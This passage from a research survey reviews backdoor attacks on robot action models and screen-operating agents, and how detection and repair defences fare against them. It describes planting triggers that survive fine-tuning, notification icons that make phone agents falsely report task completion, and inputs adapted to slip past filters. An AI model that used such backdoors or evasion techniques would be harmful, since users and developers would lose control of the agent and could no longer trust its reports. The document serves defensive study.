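Users usually fine-tune a downloaded robot model on their own tasks, which can erase a backdoor. In *Inject Once Survive Later*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked for parts of the model that this training barely changes. In OpenVLA, the vision encoder, the connector and the language model changed 100 to 1,000 times less than the parts that produce movements and read the robot's own position, so they planted their backdoor only in the stable parts.

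After clean fine-tuning on the LIBERO tasks, the method's attack success rate was 95.3%, compared with 31.7% for BadVLA. The rate was 42.2% when the whole model was poisoned and 10.8% when only the parts that change most were poisoned. The method also reached 85.9% on π0.5 and 91.7% on SpatialVLA, which was tested on a different set of simulated tasks.

On a real Franka arm, the reported ASR was 79.8%, but the arm was unreliable even without the trigger. The study calculates ASR as:

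ASR = (1 − triggered success / clean model's triggered success) × (untriggered success / clean model's untriggered success)

The result can't exceed 100%. When the task was to knock over an object, the backdoored model succeeded in 8% of triggered trials and 44% of untriggered ones, compared with 45% and 46% for a clean model. The formula therefore gives (1 − 8/45) × 44/46, or 78.6%. Over three tasks, the trigger lowered the backdoored model's success rate from 28.3% to about 5.3%. The formula measures disruption, not whether a chosen sequence of actions survived.

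After 5,000 steps of clean fine-tuning, Huang and colleagues' backdoored OpenVLA-OFT model still completed the attacker's task 73.4% of the time, down from 86.4%. Its success on normal tasks also fell, from 95.2% to 90.2%, so part of the decline on the attacker's task may reflect worse control of the arm in general. In *FlowHijack*, the version of the attack that locks the arm's pose made every triggered task in the Goal group fail before fine-tuning, and made 67.7% of them fail after 10,000 steps.

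An attacker might also be able to plant a backdoor after fine-tuning. *FlipVLA* (2026) does this without any training, by flipping a limited number of bits in the model's stored weights. The attack succeeded at least 90.2% of the time on OpenVLA-OFT and GR00T N1.7, and success on normal tasks fell by at most 1.5 percentage points. The attacker needs a way to alter the memory of the machine that runs the model.

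### How a wrong location becomes a wrong action

Screen agents need far fewer steps than robots, and a single wrong click can be enough to do harm. Many of these agents split the work in two. A planner reads the screenshot and the user's request, then chooses an action type and describes where to perform it, such as "click the Decline button". A grounding model finds the described item and returns its coordinates. The final action combines both:

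action = (type, coordinates)

*MissClick* (2026) explains that many grounding models write coordinates one digit at a time, and software then turns those digits into a click. If the horizontal scale runs from 0 to 999, writing 312 instead of 812 moves the click by half the screen's width. The agent will then press the wrong button even if the planner is correct. If the action is typing, the user's text may go into the wrong box.

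In *VisualTrap*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor in the grounding model. They put a small patch of noise at a random place in 10% of the training screenshots and replaced the correct coordinates with the patch's location. The attacker can then choose where the agent clicks by placing the patch there, perhaps inside an advertisement or a profile picture. IAG, the attack that can locate any chosen object, instead encodes a description of its target in the image.

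The backdoored Qwen2-VL-7B chose the patch's location in 94.8% of triggered tests and found the right item in 78.7% of clean ones, compared with 79.0% for a clean model. After the researchers fine-tuned it on clean data to operate phones and websites, the attack still succeeded 86.0% to 91.4% of the time on phone tasks and 97.0% to 98.4% on web tasks. In one example, the agent pressed "Accept All" on a cookie notice it should have ignored.

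Here too, how well the backdoor survived fine-tuning depended on which part of the model was poisoned. On the smaller Qwen2-VL-2B, attacks that poisoned only the vision part still succeeded about 75% of the time on both sets of phone tasks after fine-tuning, compared with 16.8% and 8.8% for attacks that poisoned only the language model.

Ye and colleagues also paired the poisoned 7B model with GPT-4o as the planner, without further fine-tuning. The attack succeeded on 87.5% of web tasks but only 41.6% of desktop tasks. They suggest that the trigger was weaker in desktop screenshots because these have a higher resolution and the model resizes large images.

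Success rates for clicks also depend on how close to the target a click must land. *IDEA* (2026), a paper on detection, requires some clicks to miss the target point by no more than 2% of the screen's width and height. On a screen 1,080 pixels wide, that is about 22 pixels horizontally. A looser rule could count clicks that would press a neighbouring button as successes.

### Choosing the action with a notification

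An attacker can also change which type of action an agent takes. In *AgentRAE*, Luo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained phone agents to respond to app icons in notifications with a different action for each icon. An attacker could trigger these actions remotely by sending the phone's owner a message. In one proposed use, the agent reports that it has finished its task when it hasn't.

The icons are small and look alike, so the attacker first trains the model to produce distinct embeddings for screens with different icons, much as MTAttack separates its triggers. The attacker then links each icon to an action. With three icons, average success rates were about 90% to 96%. When every available action had its own icon, the averages ranged from 85.1% to 99.6%.

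False activations were common, although Luo and colleagues call them rare. In the tests with all the actions, 11.0% to 25.4% of ordinary notifications set off one of the attacker's actions. At those rates, an agent that saw 40 ordinary notifications would take about four to ten unwanted actions.

The experiments used stored screenshots and scored each step separately. Even the clean agents got every step right in at most 12% of tasks. The results therefore don't show whether an attacker could guide a live phone through a longer sequence of actions by sending several notifications in a row.

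Some attacks leave the user's task intact, which may make them harder to notice. In Cheng and colleagues' backdoor, the agent takes the malicious step and then continues the user's task. *EvolvAttack* (2026) keeps the correct click and adds a command that retrieves the user's information. A test that checked only the click's location would mark that action as correct.

### Changing scenes, human intervention and new actions

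Huang and colleagues didn't test their attack in unfamiliar environments or with new arrangements of objects. An and colleagues varied their cup's size and position, and their attack still worked at least 95% of the time when the cup was between half and twice its original size. But they changed one property at a time in a simulated scene. In a real kitchen, the light may change and someone may walk in front of the camera while the arm is moving.

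None of these robot studies reports testing what happens when a person intervenes, such as by taking the cup out of the gripper, covering the trigger or repeating the instruction halfway through. The arm could return to the user's task, continue with the attacker's or stop without finishing either. Models that output movements in chunks might also respond late. At 20 actions a second, a chunk of 40 would run for two seconds before the model used another image. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes an attack, SilentDrift, that exploits this interval.

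The chosen actions have also stayed close to the training demonstrations. BackdoorVLA's simulated targets came from the benchmark, and Huang and colleagues used another pick-and-place task. A harder test would be to remove every clean demonstration of an action such as pouring, then check whether a few poisoned demonstrations could teach the robot to pour when it sees the trigger.

An attacker might not need to demonstrate the action. In text-only experiments by Hu and colleagues, documents stating the backdoor's rule in ordinary sentences worked better than examples of an agent following it. The robot studies here all planted their backdoors through demonstrations or direct changes to the weights, so they do not show whether a written rule could make a robot perform a movement that was never paired with the trigger in its training.

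## What detection and repair can find under each objective

A defender usually knows neither the trigger nor the attacker's objective, so defences look for features that backdoors tend to share. Triggered answers may repeat or contain words that don't fit. The trigger may be simple enough to reconstruct, the poisoned training examples may look unusual, or the backdoor may be confined to a few weights. Researchers developed many of these defences for image classifiers, where a backdoor usually produces one wrong label. Attackers have more objectives to choose from in multimodal models, and some of these don't produce the feature that a given defence looks for.

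Output checks examine the behaviour g, while trigger searches and input filters deal with the condition c. An output check can therefore fail because the attacker's output varies, even if the trigger is crude. An input filter can remove a crude trigger regardless of what the attacker wanted it to do.

### Answers that don't change with the picture

STRIP, a 2019 method, flags an input if the model's prediction stays the same even when the defender changes the input strongly, as Jain and colleagues explain. *Phantasia*, the paper on making a model answer the attacker's question, adapts it to vision-language models as STRIP-P. The defender blends the suspicious picture half and half with each of five other pictures, asks the same question about each blend, and calculates the perplexity of each answer. Perplexity measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict. If the model gives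 every word a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20.

Suppose the trigger makes the model write "This is a backdoor". If the trigger survives the blending, the model writes the same sentence five times, with the same perplexity each time. A clean model describes five different mixtures, so its perplexities vary. The scores separated nearly all triggered pictures from clean ones for both Shadowcast and AnyDoor, an attack with a fixed output.

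Redirected answers don't have this regularity. A model that lists the colours in each blend gives five different answers, as a clean model would. STRIP-P still detected redirection when the form of the answer didn't suit the task, such as "A house" in place of a caption, but it failed when the form was normal. It seems to have detected the odd form rather than the replaced question. The scoring may explain this, because the paper's algorithm takes the mean of the five perplexities, although its text describes their variance, and two-word answers may have a different typical perplexity from full captions.

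A perceptual hijack should be easier to catch, because the model keeps describing the attacker's picture no matter what the defender blends into the input. Targeted refusals also repeat, but a clean model also repeats its refusals of harmful requests, so the check could raise false alarms. The STRIP-P experiments covered neither objective.

### Words that don't fit

ONION-R, the other check in *Phantasia*, looks for words that make a sentence less natural. It gives each word i in an answer s the score:

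Fᵢ = PPL(s) − PPL(s without word i)

PPL is perplexity, measured by a separate language model. For example, if the caption "A dog runs bad model on the beach" has a perplexity of 300 and removing "dog" raises it to 320, "dog" scores −20. If removing "model" instead lowers it to 180, "model" scores 120. The filter deletes the highest-scoring word, recalculates and repeats until the sentence looks normal. It then deletes anything left between the first and last deleted words, which helps remove inserted phrases of several words.

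This filter cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 98.2% to 1.8% for TrojVLM and from 93.2% to 2.9% for VLOOD. TrojVLM inserts its text at a random point in a caption, which makes the sentences very awkward. A fluent advertisement after a complete answer would probably stand out less. The results also don't show how often the filter damages ordinary captions.

ONION-R removed nothing from redirected answers. The attack success rate didn't change for captions or for questions about images, because a true list of colours is normal English. The same problem should arise with any objective whose output reads naturally, including refusals, false descriptions and subtly slanted opinions.

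### Checking the answer against another model

If a caption's wording doesn't reveal the attack, the defender needs another source of information about the picture. Lin and colleagues, whose attack lets an attacker choose any caption after training, suggest comparing the results of several encoders, but they don't report testing this.

In *Robust Defense Strategies for Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, Hossain, Sajeeda and colleagues (2025) tested a related idea on CLIP. They planted a patch that made CLIP rank "umbrella" first among the objects in a picture, then passed CLIP's list of objects to a segmentation model, which finds the region of a picture that matches a given word. If the segmentation model found no umbrella, the disagreement suggested that the picture contained a trigger. The method identified 87.4% to 90.1% of triggered pictures, but the paper doesn't report the corresponding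 false-alarm rate.

Hossain and colleagues also used the affected labels to choose clean data for fine-tuning. This lowered the attack success rate on the full-size CLIP from 94.6% to 13.87%, while CleanCLIP lowered it to 17.0%. Most of their triggers were visible patches.

The check works because the false answer names something that isn't in the picture. It would miss the false answer in the driving example, which names the second-closest object, because that object is in the picture. To catch it, the second model would have to estimate distance as well as find objects.

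### Reconstructing the trigger

Some defences test the model before anyone uses it. For each possible wrong answer, the defender searches for one small change that, applied to many clean inputs, makes the model give that answer. If the search succeeds much more easily for one answer than for the rest, the model probably has a backdoor.

TIJO, the method by Sur and colleagues, searches for the image and text triggers of a two-key backdoor together. In simplified notation, it minimises:

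average over clean examples of ℓ(M(D(x) ⊕ f, q ⊕ t), ŷ)

M is the model that answers questions, and D is the separate object detector that supplies its visual features. The search adjusts the added words t and a pattern f, which it adds to the features of every detected object. Because the pattern is added to the features, the detector can't drop it and leave the search without a useful signal. The defender repeats the search for every possible answer ŷ and keeps the lowest loss. A simple classifier, trained on models known to be clean or backdoored, uses that loss to classify M as one or the other.

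The table gives the AUC, which is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| What the search adjusts | Text trigger only | Plain patch only | Optimised patch only | Two keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.98 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Image features | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.67 |
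| Both | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

The best earlier method scored 0.60 on two-key backdoors. TIJO did better when the patch was a plain colour (0.97) than when the attacker had optimised it (0.86). Some clean models also had a loss near zero, so a low loss is evidence of a backdoor but doesn't prove there is one. In those clean models, a change nobody had planted could produce the same answer on almost any input.

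The search is manageable when a model chooses from a fixed list of answers. With 3,000 possible answers, the defender runs 3,000 searches, one for each answer. If the backdoor works in only one of 20 tasks and the defender doesn't know which, each search has to be repeated with questions from every task, for a total of 60,000 searches. Models that write free text have no such list, and even ten-word sentences made from 1,000 common words give 10³⁰ candidates.

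Redirection has no single answer ŷ, because the output the attacker wants differs from picture to picture. The defender would have to guess the attacker's question and search for a trigger that makes the model answer it. A trigger generator such as IAG's makes this harder, because it produces a different pattern for every picture and target.

Several fixed targets complicate repair more than detection. A defender can reject the model after finding one trigger, but has to find every trigger to repair the model and keep using it. TIJO keeps only the answer with the lowest loss, so it would need changes to find them all.

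Checks at the time of use, such as STRIP-P, don't have to discover the right task or key word, because any input that activates the backdoor already meets its condition, however complicated. But STRIP-P can act only after the attack has begun, and only if the trigger still works after STRIP-P changes the picture.

### Unusual training samples

Someone who trains on data from strangers can screen it first. Jain and colleagues describe one standard approach, in which the defender computes an embedding for each training example, looks for directions in which a small group stands apart, and removes that group. *Selective Channel Restoration for Backdoored Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes BYE, a method for vision-language models that instead uses the model's attention patterns to look for suspicious samples. Screening can't help a developer who downloads a finished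 model or connector without its training data.

Wang, Pang and colleagues ran a recent detector on the training data for MTAttack, their attack with several triggers, and for the older VL-Trojan. The detector's AUC was 0.69 for MTAttack and 0.79 for VL-Trojan. They then removed the most suspicious samples before training. The table shows the results, in percent, for LLaVA-1.5-7B with four targets.

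| Samples removed | VL-Trojan, right target | VL-Trojan, another trigger's target | MTAttack, right target | MTAttack, another trigger's target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.18 | 7.73 | 98.13 | 1.85 |
| 5% | 92.33 | 7.65 | 97.75 | 2.25 |
| 10% | 88.10 | 11.78 | 98.10 | 1.85 |
| 20% | 63.70 | 36.20 | 96.80 | 3.20 |

The two VL-Trojan columns in the last row add up to 99.9%, so nearly every triggered picture still produced one of the attacker's captions after screening. The attack appears much weaker only because the model became worse at telling the triggers apart. This would hinder an attacker who needs a particular caption, but it would do little to protect users, because all four captions are false.

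The amount of poison also helps explain why MTAttack survived. Each trigger had 800 examples, so a filter that removed half would leave 400. With a single target and 400 examples, MTAttack reached 99.9% on LLaVA.

What detection and repair can find depends more on how the attacker builds the poisoned examples than on the attacker's objective. A redirected answer accurately describes the picture, so a check that compares pictures with their captions may find nothing wrong. When the trigger is an ordinary object, defenders have little left to examine except the answers.

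### Repairing the weights

Fine-tuning on clean data is the simplest repair, and it needs no knowledge of the trigger. Fine-pruning removes the parts of a network that are inactive on clean inputs, then fine-tunes the rest. Wang, Bai and colleagues tried both on a PandaGPT connector they had poisoned using images. The poisoned connector makes the model write a fixed phrase when the embedding of an altered input, in any modality, is close to a chosen embedding. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in percent, along with SPICE, a measure of whether captions mention the right objects, attributes and relations.

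| Repair | Images | Audio | Text embeddings | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.5 | 99.2 | 99.4 | 0.185 |
| Fine-tuning, 10 epochs | 97.5 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 0.191 |
| Fine-tuning, 20 epochs | 81.0 | 99.2 | 99.5 | 0.188 |
| Pruning 30% | 96.2 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 0.171 |
| Pruning 40% | 4.0 | 15.0 | 25.0 | 0.165 |

Pruning 40% of the connector nearly stopped activation through images but lowered the SPICE score by about 11%. Wang, Bai and colleagues consider this a poor trade-off, but a cautious developer might accept it.

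After 20 epochs of fine-tuning, the attack success figures are almost the same as those from the direct search on a clean connector. Much of the remaining success may therefore not depend on the backdoor, but the two searches differ, so the match doesn't prove that fine-tuning removed it. Testing a clean connector with the same attack procedure used on the repaired one would help settle this.

Clean fine-tuning also failed to remove MTAttack. After Wang, Pang and colleagues fine-tuned a poisoned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on twice as much clean data as the poisoning run used, the attack success rate was still above 80%.

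A more selective repair replaces only the suspicious parts of the connector. Liu, Zhang and colleagues observed that small changes to a backdoored connector's weights harm its normal answers more than the same changes to a clean connector. Their method, PSR, uses this fragility to choose which channels to repair, where a channel is one of the numbers that a layer puts out. It replaces each channel's output uᵢ with:

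ũᵢ = uᵢ θᵢ (1 + δᵢ)

First, PSR searches for small disturbances δ that do the most damage on clean examples. It then adjusts the scores θ, which start at 1, to limit that damage, so the most fragile channels end up with the lowest scores. Finally, it restores the original weights of the lowest-scoring channels, up to a fixed share of each layer. With a 10% share, it restores 410 channels in a layer of 4,096.

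The table shows the ASR on COCO captions for four of the six attacks tested. "Random" is presumably the same restoration with randomly chosen channels.

| Model and attack | No defence | Clean fine-tuning | Random | PSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, small patch | 99.4 | 99.4 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5, blended image | 95.4 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5, TrojVLM | 93.5 | 93.5 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
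| LLaVA-1.5, VLOOD | 98.7 | 98.7 | 34.1 | 0.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, small patch | 99.3 | 99.3 | 53.5 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, blended image | 91.7 | 0.0 | 16.4 | 1.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, TrojVLM | 97.4 | 97.3 | 67.8 | 0.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, VLOOD | 91.5 | 91.8 | 22.4 | 0.0 |

Clean fine-tuning either removed a backdoor completely or did almost nothing. PSR worked in all 12 tests and lowered the caption score by at most 4.7 points. On LLaVA, though, restoring random channels worked nearly as well against three of these attacks, so choosing the right channels mattered mainly on Qwen.

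PSR needs a trusted copy of the original connector. A developer who fine-tuned a well-known model on doubtful data will have one, but a developer who downloaded the only connector available for a new pair of models won't. PSR also assumes that the damage is in the connector, so it can't repair a poisoned encoder or language model. The experiments don't show whether a connector that redirects instructions is equally fragile.

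### Repairing CLIP

Zhang, He and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Multimodal Backdoored Models by Repulsive Visual Prompt Tuning*, left CLIP's weights alone and added a small set of trainable vectors to the later layers of its image encoder. Their loss is:

loss = L_CE + α L_FR

L_CE is low when CLIP classifies clean pictures correctly. L_FR is the average cosine similarity between the new internal features and those of the backdoored encoder, so minimizing it pushes the two apart. Training on both terms should keep only the features that help with classification, which should remove the trigger's features because a trigger never helps to classify clean pictures.

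With 16 clean pictures per class, this defence cut the attack success rate (ASR) of BadCLIP on ImageNet from 99.83% to 2.76%, while CleanCLIP only reduced it to 89.70%. Accuracy on clean pictures hardly changed. The ASR was still only 3.39% when the training pictures included none from the attacker's target class, so the defender doesn't need to guess the target.

The repair also worked in other uses of CLIP. In a search test, a poisoned picture appeared in the top ten results for 74.67% of captions about the target before the repair and for none afterwards. When CLIP was the encoder of LLaVA-1.5-13B, the repair reduced the share of captions that named the target from 95.12% to zero, but it also lowered caption quality from 6.22 to 4.51 on BLEU.

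Discarding features lowers accuracy on unfamiliar pictures. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that classifiers often mislabel, it fell from 30.80% to 16.84%. This could be a problem for a general search engine, whose users search for things that no list of classes covers.

Success on one kind of search doesn't guarantee success on another. A weak clean-up can make a retriever look benign while leaving its backdoor in place.

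### Filtering and editing the input

Compressing or blurring every picture takes little compute and can disrupt an altered input even if the defender knows nothing about the backdoor. In tests on the poisoned connector, Wang, Bai and colleagues found that JPEG compression reduced the ASR for images to zero at all three quality settings. Stronger blurring also reduced it to zero. Reducing the number of colour levels worked only at the strongest setting, and the mildest setting left the ASR at 98.9%.

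The protection disappeared when the attacker prepared inputs for the particular filter. The ASR then returned to 82.5–93.0% with JPEG compression and to at least 97.0% with the other two filters. A filter therefore helps mainly against attackers who don't expect it.

MTAttack kept an ASR of 95.5% to 97.4% on LLaVA after blurring, cropping or JPEG compression. Wang, Pang and colleagues had prepared its triggers with these filters in mind and applied them to the training pictures too, so the test favoured the attack. JPEG compression cut VL-Trojan's ASR to 35.1%, but another 62.9% of triggered pictures produced the caption meant for a different trigger. As with sample screening, compression mostly mixed up the targets without disabling the backdoor.

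*Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* reports that image regions containing a trigger draw the model's attention away from the user's text. Its method, CleanSight, compares the attention on the image with the attention on the text and, if the ratio is abnormal, deletes the image regions that receive the most attention. Redirection may not produce an abnormal ratio. In the examples in *Phantasia*, the triggered model attended to the objects it was describing, though CleanSight wasn't run on that model.

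Editing only the suspicious region should do less harm to the rest of a picture. CLIPGuard, from Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP*, needs no access to CLIP's weights. It divides the picture into a grid, covers one cell at a time, and measures how far the embedding moves:

Δᵢ = ‖f(x with cell i covered) − f(x)‖

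Suppose the crossing photograph has the embedding (0.6, 0.8). Covering a piece of wall might change it to (0.62, 0.78), a shift of about 0.03, while covering the sticker might change it to (1, 0), a shift of about 0.89. CLIPGuard outlines the objects in the most sensitive cells, checks how much each one affects the match between picture and text, and paints over those that score too high.

Across seven attacks and two image datasets, the average attack success rate was between 3.2% and 4.2%, and the lowest single result was 1.05%. Accuracy on clean images fell by about six percentage points on STL-10, a dataset of small photographs, and by three to four on a subset of ImageNet. Each ImageNet image took about a second to process.

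CLIPGuard also reduced the ASR from 87.44% to 5.82% in an "all-to-all" setting, which usually means that the target depends on the picture's true class, so the trigger has many targets. The result supports the idea that removing the trigger works regardless of the objective. Removal should work less well when the trigger is an ordinary object, such as the upside-down cup, because painting over it would also remove something the user may want to ask about.

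### Which combinations have results

Most of the evidence concerns fixed outputs. In the table, "untested" means that no experiment described above covers that combination. Percentages are ASRs, and the table leaves out detectors designed for robots or screen agents.

| Objective | Output checks | Trigger reconstruction | Sample screening | Repair of the weights or features | Filtering or editing the input |
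|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed or added text | ONION-R: 98.2% to 1.8% for TrojVLM | TIJO: AUC 0.95–0.99 for triggers in one modality | BYE targets such attacks; no figure given | PSR: 1.7% or less; connector attack: 81.0–99.5% after 20 epochs of fine-tuning | Connector attack: 0% with JPEG, but 82.5–93.0% for adapted inputs |
| Instruction redirection (*Phantasia*) | ONION-R removed nothing; STRIP-P detected only answers in an unsuitable form | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
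| Changed search results (CLIP) | Untested | Untested | Untested | Prompt tuning: 74.67% to 0%; BadCLIP++ kept 96.6% after CleanCLIP | Untested |
| Several fixed targets (MTAttack) | Untested | Untested | AUC 0.69; 96.8% after removing 20% of samples | Above 80% after clean fine-tuning | 95.5–97.4% after filtering |
| Two keys, one in each modality | Untested | TIJO: AUC 0.92 | Untested | Prompt tuning: 0.11% for a version adapted to CLIP | CLIPGuard: 2.2–4.2% for a version adapted to CLIP |
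| Trigger that depends on the task | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Chosen robot actions | Untested | Untested | Untested | OpenVLA-OFT: 73.4% after clean fine-tuning | Untested |
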